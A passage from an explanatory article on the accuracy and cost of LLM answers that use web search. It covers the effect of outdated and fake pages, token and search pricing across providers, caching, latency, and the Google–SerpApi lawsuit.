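| Correct pages only | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages about a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With fake pages as well, web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| With fake pages as well, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did relatively little harm, since the model could choose the newest page. Pages about a slightly different question were harder to reject because they were often newer than the correct one. For example, a page might give a record for artists when the question was about all winners of the award. The fake pages were either old claims with new dates or correct pages with a name replaced.

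The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses to decide which pages to trust. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the addresses of correct and fake pages lowered it by 23.6 points. In 2023, removing all such details from FreshPrompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy by less than a point, perhaps because fewer of the search results conflicted.

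When search results included fake pages and showed web addresses, having a model judge each page before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. Without fake pages, the same step lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8%, so it may not be worth adding for ordinary search results.

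## What a searched answer costs

The search fees in Kale's tests came to about one cent per question, but OpenAI and Anthropic also charge for the text that a search adds to the prompt. The full bill for one question is:

cost = searches × search fee + input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Input tokens cover the question, any demonstrations and the search results. After each search, the model processes everything so far again, so the user can pay for the same results more than once. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, search results count as input at every later search step of the same answer and again in later turns of the conversation. Output tokens cover the answer, the model's search queries and any reasoning, which Google includes in its output price as "thinking tokens".

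Suppose a question has 200 tokens and its answer 100. Anthropic charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, so an answer without search costs $0.0002 + $0.0005 = $0.0007. Adding one search, with a $0.01 fee and 8,000 tokens of results that cost $0.008 to process, raises the total to $0.0187, about 27 times as much.

The 8,000 tokens are an assumption. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists that number as a fixed charge per search only for two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. For other models using the standard search tool, OpenAI charges for the text the model receives. *10 Best AI Search Tools for Agents in 2026* (Virinaitė, 2026) applies the figure to OpenAI's searches in general, which could be quite inaccurate for some models.

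Long answers can cost more than the search. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample usage record for a reply with one search, 14,573 input tokens (most of them cached) and 6,039 output tokens. At Haiku's prices, that reply would cost about 5 cents, 60% of it for output.

The worked example leaves out a few small costs. The model reads the question once before it searches, and it writes a query. Anthropic also adds 496 tokens of instructions to a Haiku prompt that offers a tool, which costs 0.05 cents even if the model never searches.

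### Prices in late 2026

The table combines prices from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Brave's *Getting started* and SerpApi's *Plans and Pricing*. The OpenAI and Brave prices are from late November 2026, Anthropic's from early October and Google's from mid-August.

| Service | Fee per 1,000 searches | Charge for retrieved text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, standard search tool | $10 | Model's input price |
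| OpenAI, preview tool, non-reasoning models | $25 | None |
| Anthropic | $10 | Model's input price |
| Google, Gemini 3 models | $14, after 5,000 free a month | See below |
| Brave Search | $5, with $5 of free credit a month | None from Brave |
| Brave Answers | $4 | $5 per million tokens, input and output |
| SerpApi | $25 on the smallest paid plan, $3.75 at a million searches a month | None from SerpApi |

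Brave Search and SerpApi only deliver results, so the developer must also pay a model provider to process them. Brave Answers also writes the answer. The note beside Google's fee covers only the per-query charge, so a developer should check a real bill before assuming that the retrieved text is free.

Other sources often give Google's price as $14 to $35. Virinaitė attributes the higher figure to the older Gemini 2.5 models. Bhattacharya and Gazi (2026), in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search*, give $35 for Pro models and $14 for Flash, but Google also lists $14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) also gives $14 for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

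Google's two prices also use different units. According to a reply to Nishita_Vaid in *Gemini API Grounding*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the $35 rate covered a whole request, however many searches it ran. The $14 rate applies to each search, so a request with three searches now costs 4.2 cents instead of 3.5. The new price is lower only if requests average fewer than 2.5 searches.

Virinaitė lists prices per 1,000 searches of $7 for Exa, $5 to $8 for Tavily and $5 for Perplexity's search-only service, all independent services, and concludes that built-in search costs two to seven times as much per query as a dedicated service. Oxylabs, which sells such a service, published the article, and the comparison leaves out the cost of tokens. If Brave returned the same 8,000 tokens to Haiku, the answer would cost 1.37 cents, and an answer using built-in search would cost only 36% more.

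### The price of each extra correct answer

Haiku's accuracy on older facts in Kale's test rose from 41.4% to 74.7% with about one search per question. At the prices in the worked example, searching adds 1.8 cents per question, so each extra correct answer costs 1.8 ÷ 0.333 = 5.4 cents. The table shows the same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for facts that had changed since training, assuming one search per question throughout.

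| Model and questions | Added cost per question | Gain (points) | Cost per extra correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5, older facts | 1.8 cents | 33.3 | 5.4 cents |
| Sonnet 4.6, older facts | 2.6 cents | 13.7 | 19 cents |
| Haiku 4.5, changed facts | 1.8 cents | 60.8 | 3.0 cents |
| Sonnet 4.6, changed facts | 2.6 cents | 66.2 | 3.9 cents |

The Sonnet figures here use the prices of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2 and $10 per million tokens. Sonnet searched twice on some of the changed facts, which would raise its cost a little. Its gain on older facts is uncertain because Kale's tables conflict.

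On older facts, each extra correct answer gained by searching costs about three and a half times as much with Sonnet as with Haiku. This is mainly because Sonnet could already answer most of the questions without searching, and partly because its tokens are more expensive. On changed facts, neither model could answer without searching, and their costs are close.

A developer can also spend less by searching on only some questions. For Haiku, searching on 40% of questions would add an average of 0.72 cents per question. Choosing those questions at random would give 40% of the accuracy gain, so each extra correct answer would still cost 5.4 cents.

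A perfect rule would do much better. Searching corrected 295 of Haiku's 783 closed-book answers on older facts, or 38%, so a program that searched for only those 295 would stay within the 40% limit. Each extra correct answer would cost 1.9 cents, and accuracy would reach about 79%, since the program would also avoid the searches that turned correct answers wrong. Any real rule would fall somewhere in between.

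Confidence rules like the one Dong and colleagues tested need a closed-book answer first. That answer costs only 0.07 cents at Haiku's prices, so the rule would save money if it skipped at least 4% of searches, a much smaller share than it had to skip to save time.

### Several searches

The bill rises faster than the number of searches because the model rereads all the earlier results after each new search. If every search adds the same amount of text, the model reads n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 times that amount over n searches, which is six times for three searches and 55 times for ten.

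Prompt caching reduces the cost of rereading, because the provider charges less for the start of a prompt if it has already processed that text. For Haiku, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. The table applies these prices to the worked example, with 8,000 tokens of results per search.

| Searches | Search fees | Total without caching | Total with caching |
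| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 cent | 1.9 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 3 | 3 cents | 7.9 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 10 | 10 cents | 54.3 cents | 23.7 cents |

Caching slightly raises the cost of a single search, because there is a charge for storing text that is never reused. With ten searches, caching cuts the total cost by more than half.

Without caching, the second and third searches together add 6 cents to the cost of an answer. If they raised accuracy by another 5 percentage points, each extra correct answer would cost about $1.21. That may be poor value for a simple fact, but one search may not be enough to answer a multi-step question.

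For the hardest questions, tokens can cost far more than searches. The coordinating agent in *ArcticSwarm* used 21.75 million tokens per question. At $1 per million, that would cost almost $22, or about $2.20 if nearly all the tokens were cached and billed at Haiku's rate for cached tokens.

A cap on searches limits the bill, although it may prevent the search that would have found the answer. One request can run several searches, according to *Heads up*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, so developers may not notice how many they are paying for. They can check the response, which lists the search calls, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in a reply in *How can I accurately know the number of times web_search tool is*.

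### A larger model instead of a search

On older facts, switching to a larger model can be much cheaper than searching. In Kale's test, Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.1% closed-book, almost the same as Haiku with search (74.7%). At Sonnet 5.5's prices, a closed-book answer costs 0.14 cents, about a thirteenth of the 1.87 cents for Haiku with search.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that small models with search could beat a large model without it. They compared the computation each used, but a developer who uses built-in search also pays a fee that doesn't depend on the model's size.

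Reasoning can cancel the larger model's saving. At $10 per million output tokens, about 1,700 reasoning tokens would make its answer as expensive as Haiku's searched one. A larger model also can't replace search for facts that changed after it was trained.

### Less text in the prompt

Removing a few snippets saves very little because they are so short. Ten snippets of roughly 100 tokens each add 1,000 tokens, which cost 0.1 cents at Haiku's price. With a Brave search, the whole answer would cost 0.67 cents.

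Cutting the ten snippets to five would save 0.05 cents per question. In the 2023 tests of FreshPrompt, going from five pieces of evidence to ten raised GPT-4's Strict accuracy by 5 points, which at today's Haiku prices would cost 1 cent per extra correct answer. Going from ten to 15 added 2 points, which would cost 2.5 cents per extra correct answer. A newer model might gain less, but the extra snippets would still be cheap compared with another search.

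Some services charge more for extra results. Exa's $7 covers up to ten results per search, and each further result adds $1 per 1,000 searches, according to Virinaitė. Five more results would add half a cent per question, ten times the cost of reading them as snippets. SerpApi charges the same however many results it returns.

Anthropic charges no fee for opening a full page, only for the tokens in it, and estimates that an average page has about 2,500. Reading five more pages of that length would cost 1.25 cents, so if they raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, each extra correct answer would cost 62.5 cents. A research paper in PDF can have about 125,000 tokens, which would cost 12.5 cents, so Anthropic lets developers limit how much of a page the model receives.

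Opening a page can still be better value than searching again. In the worked example, a second search without caching would add about 2.6 cents, including 0.8 cents for rereading the first results, while opening an average page would add about 1.1 cents. The page would probably also be more useful for questions like those about athletes' clubs in the tests by Walters and colleagues, where snippets often named the old club.

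Filtering the results before Claude reads them also saves tokens, and Anthropic doesn't charge for running the filtering code. According to Anthropic, customers who use Claude through Google Cloud get only the basic tool, without filtering.

### Demonstrations and repeated questions

Demonstrations with their own search results, as in FreshPrompt, can take up more of the prompt than the evidence for the question being asked. Five demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would add 0.5 cents to every question at Haiku's price. Shorter demonstrations would save most of that, probably without much loss of accuracy, since tripling the number of demonstrations didn't help GPT-4.

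Caching can cut the cost of these five demonstrations to 0.05 cents per question if users ask questions often enough to keep the stored text from expiring. The saving applies only to text that is identical at the start of each prompt, so the demonstrations have to come before the new question and its search results, as they already do in FreshPrompt.

A program can also save whole answers and reuse them. Bhattacharya and Gazi describe a system that turns each query into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. It compares a new query with earlier ones from the same session by cosine similarity, and if one scores at least 0.90, it returns that query's saved answer without calling the model. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94.

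If a fifth of a service's questions were repeats of this kind, reusing answers would cut its bill by about a fifth. Bhattacharya and Gazi report that 89.3% of their system's lookups in its cache database succeeded, but those lookups include conversation history and other stored data, so the figure isn't the share of searches avoided.

Saved answers can become outdated, so the system deletes them after five minutes. That limit suits the weather but is much shorter than necessary for historical facts. A similarity score can also miss an important difference between questions. Two questions about who was president of Mozambique in different years might score above 0.90 but need different answers.

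### As tokens get cheaper

Search fees make up a larger share of the bill when tokens are cheap. The table shows the worked example at the prices of four current models. The last row uses OpenAI's discounted Flex rates.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Closed-book | With one search | Fee's share of bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | 0.7 cents | 9.7 cents | 10% |
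| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | 0.14 cents | 2.7 cents | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 and $5 | 0.07 cents | 1.9 cents | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Flex | $0.05 and $0.25 | 0.0035 cents | 1.04 cents | 96% |

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, but the price fell to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. A one-cent search would have added about 3% to the January 2025 price, but it costs 25 times as much as the later price per question.

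How fast prices fall varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research by Epoch AI, which estimated that token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

If token prices fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, Haiku's answer without a search would cost 92% less, but its answer with a search would fall only from 1.87 to 1.07 cents. The search fee would make up 94% of that cost. Each extra correct answer gained by searching for older facts would cost 3.2 cents instead of 5.4, or 3.0 cents if tokens were free.

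Search fees have fallen much less consistently. Anthropic already charged $10 per 1,000 searches in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API*). Brave says its cheapest paid plan cost $3 per 1,000 in October 2025, and it now charges $5.

The largest providers have made bigger cuts. OpenAI used to charge $30 to $50 per 1,000 searches with GPT-4o, according to *How is gpt-4o-search-preview priced?*, a thread on its forum. Google charged $35 per 1,000 requests when it introduced search for Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*. Google's new, lower fee applies to each search instead of each request.

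### Waiting time

Each search also makes the user wait while the model writes a query, the search service responds and the model reads the results. Syftly's *Cheapest web search API* (2026) gives rough response times of 0.67 seconds for Brave and 1.2 seconds for Exa. Three Brave searches in a row would take about two seconds, on top of the model's own time. Sending the queries at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the fees, and it works only if no query depends on the answer to another.

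Developers can pay for speed. For twice the price, SerpApi's responses are 2.2 times as fast on average, and the slowest 1% are 4.2 times as fast. Doubling the price again makes them only 9.6% faster on average. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the token price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's Ultrafast service costs three times the standard token price for its GPT-6.2 models, rising to six times in March 2027. Both model services speed up the model's reading and writing, but not the search.

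Questions that don't need an immediate answer cost less, though the discount may apply only to tokens. Google halves its token prices for batch jobs, which run later, but still charges $14 per 1,000 searches. With a $10 search fee, half-price tokens would lower the worked example's bill by only 23%.

### Whether the studies' search services still exist

Google's Custom Search JSON API, which Lazaridou and colleagues used, closes on 1 January 2027. Until then, Google accepts no new customers and limits existing ones to 10,000 queries a day. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, Google suggests Vertex AI Search as a replacement for searching up to 50 websites. Developers who need to search the whole web have to fill in a form. They then get an individual quote because Google publishes no price, according to heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*.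 Virinaitė reports that Microsoft's Bing search service for developers closed in 2025.

SerpApi, which supplied the search results for FreshPrompt, charges $25 a month for 1,000 searches on its smallest paid plan. That is the same rate as OpenAI's preview tool and more per search than any other built-in tool in the price table. At 15,000 searches a month, SerpApi's price falls to $10 per 1,000, matching OpenAI's and Anthropic's $10 rate, and larger plans cost less per search.

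But SerpApi collects Google's results without Google's permission, and in December 2025 Google announced a lawsuit to stop it. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025), Google's general counsel accused the company of bypassing security measures that protect copyrighted material in search results.

A US court dismissed Google's DMCA claims against SerpApi in July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* reports that the judge distinguished between ordinary results and copyrighted content, such as images in Google's knowledge panels. Google filed an amended complaint, and the court dismissed that too. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's practices are lawful. Google had until 30 November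 to amend its complaint again.

SerpApi offers customers up to $2 million of legal cover for collecting search data, but only on plans costing $150 a month or more. The cover may matter to a company, but it wouldn't help if SerpApi lost access to Google's results.

*Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October that Google was also blocking more attempts at automated collection than it had in a long time. The disruption began around 11 September. DemandSphere, which tracks where websites appear in Google's results, got wrong results on 11% of its daily checks, according to *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026). Another tracking company, Nozzle, found them on 8% of pages.

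These figures don't show how often SerpApi returns wrong results, which would be a more serious problem than failed searches. A program can retry a failed search, but a believable page of wrong results goes straight into the prompt. Developers who don't need Google's results can use Brave, which has its own index and supplied the search tool for Google DeepMind's FACTS tests.
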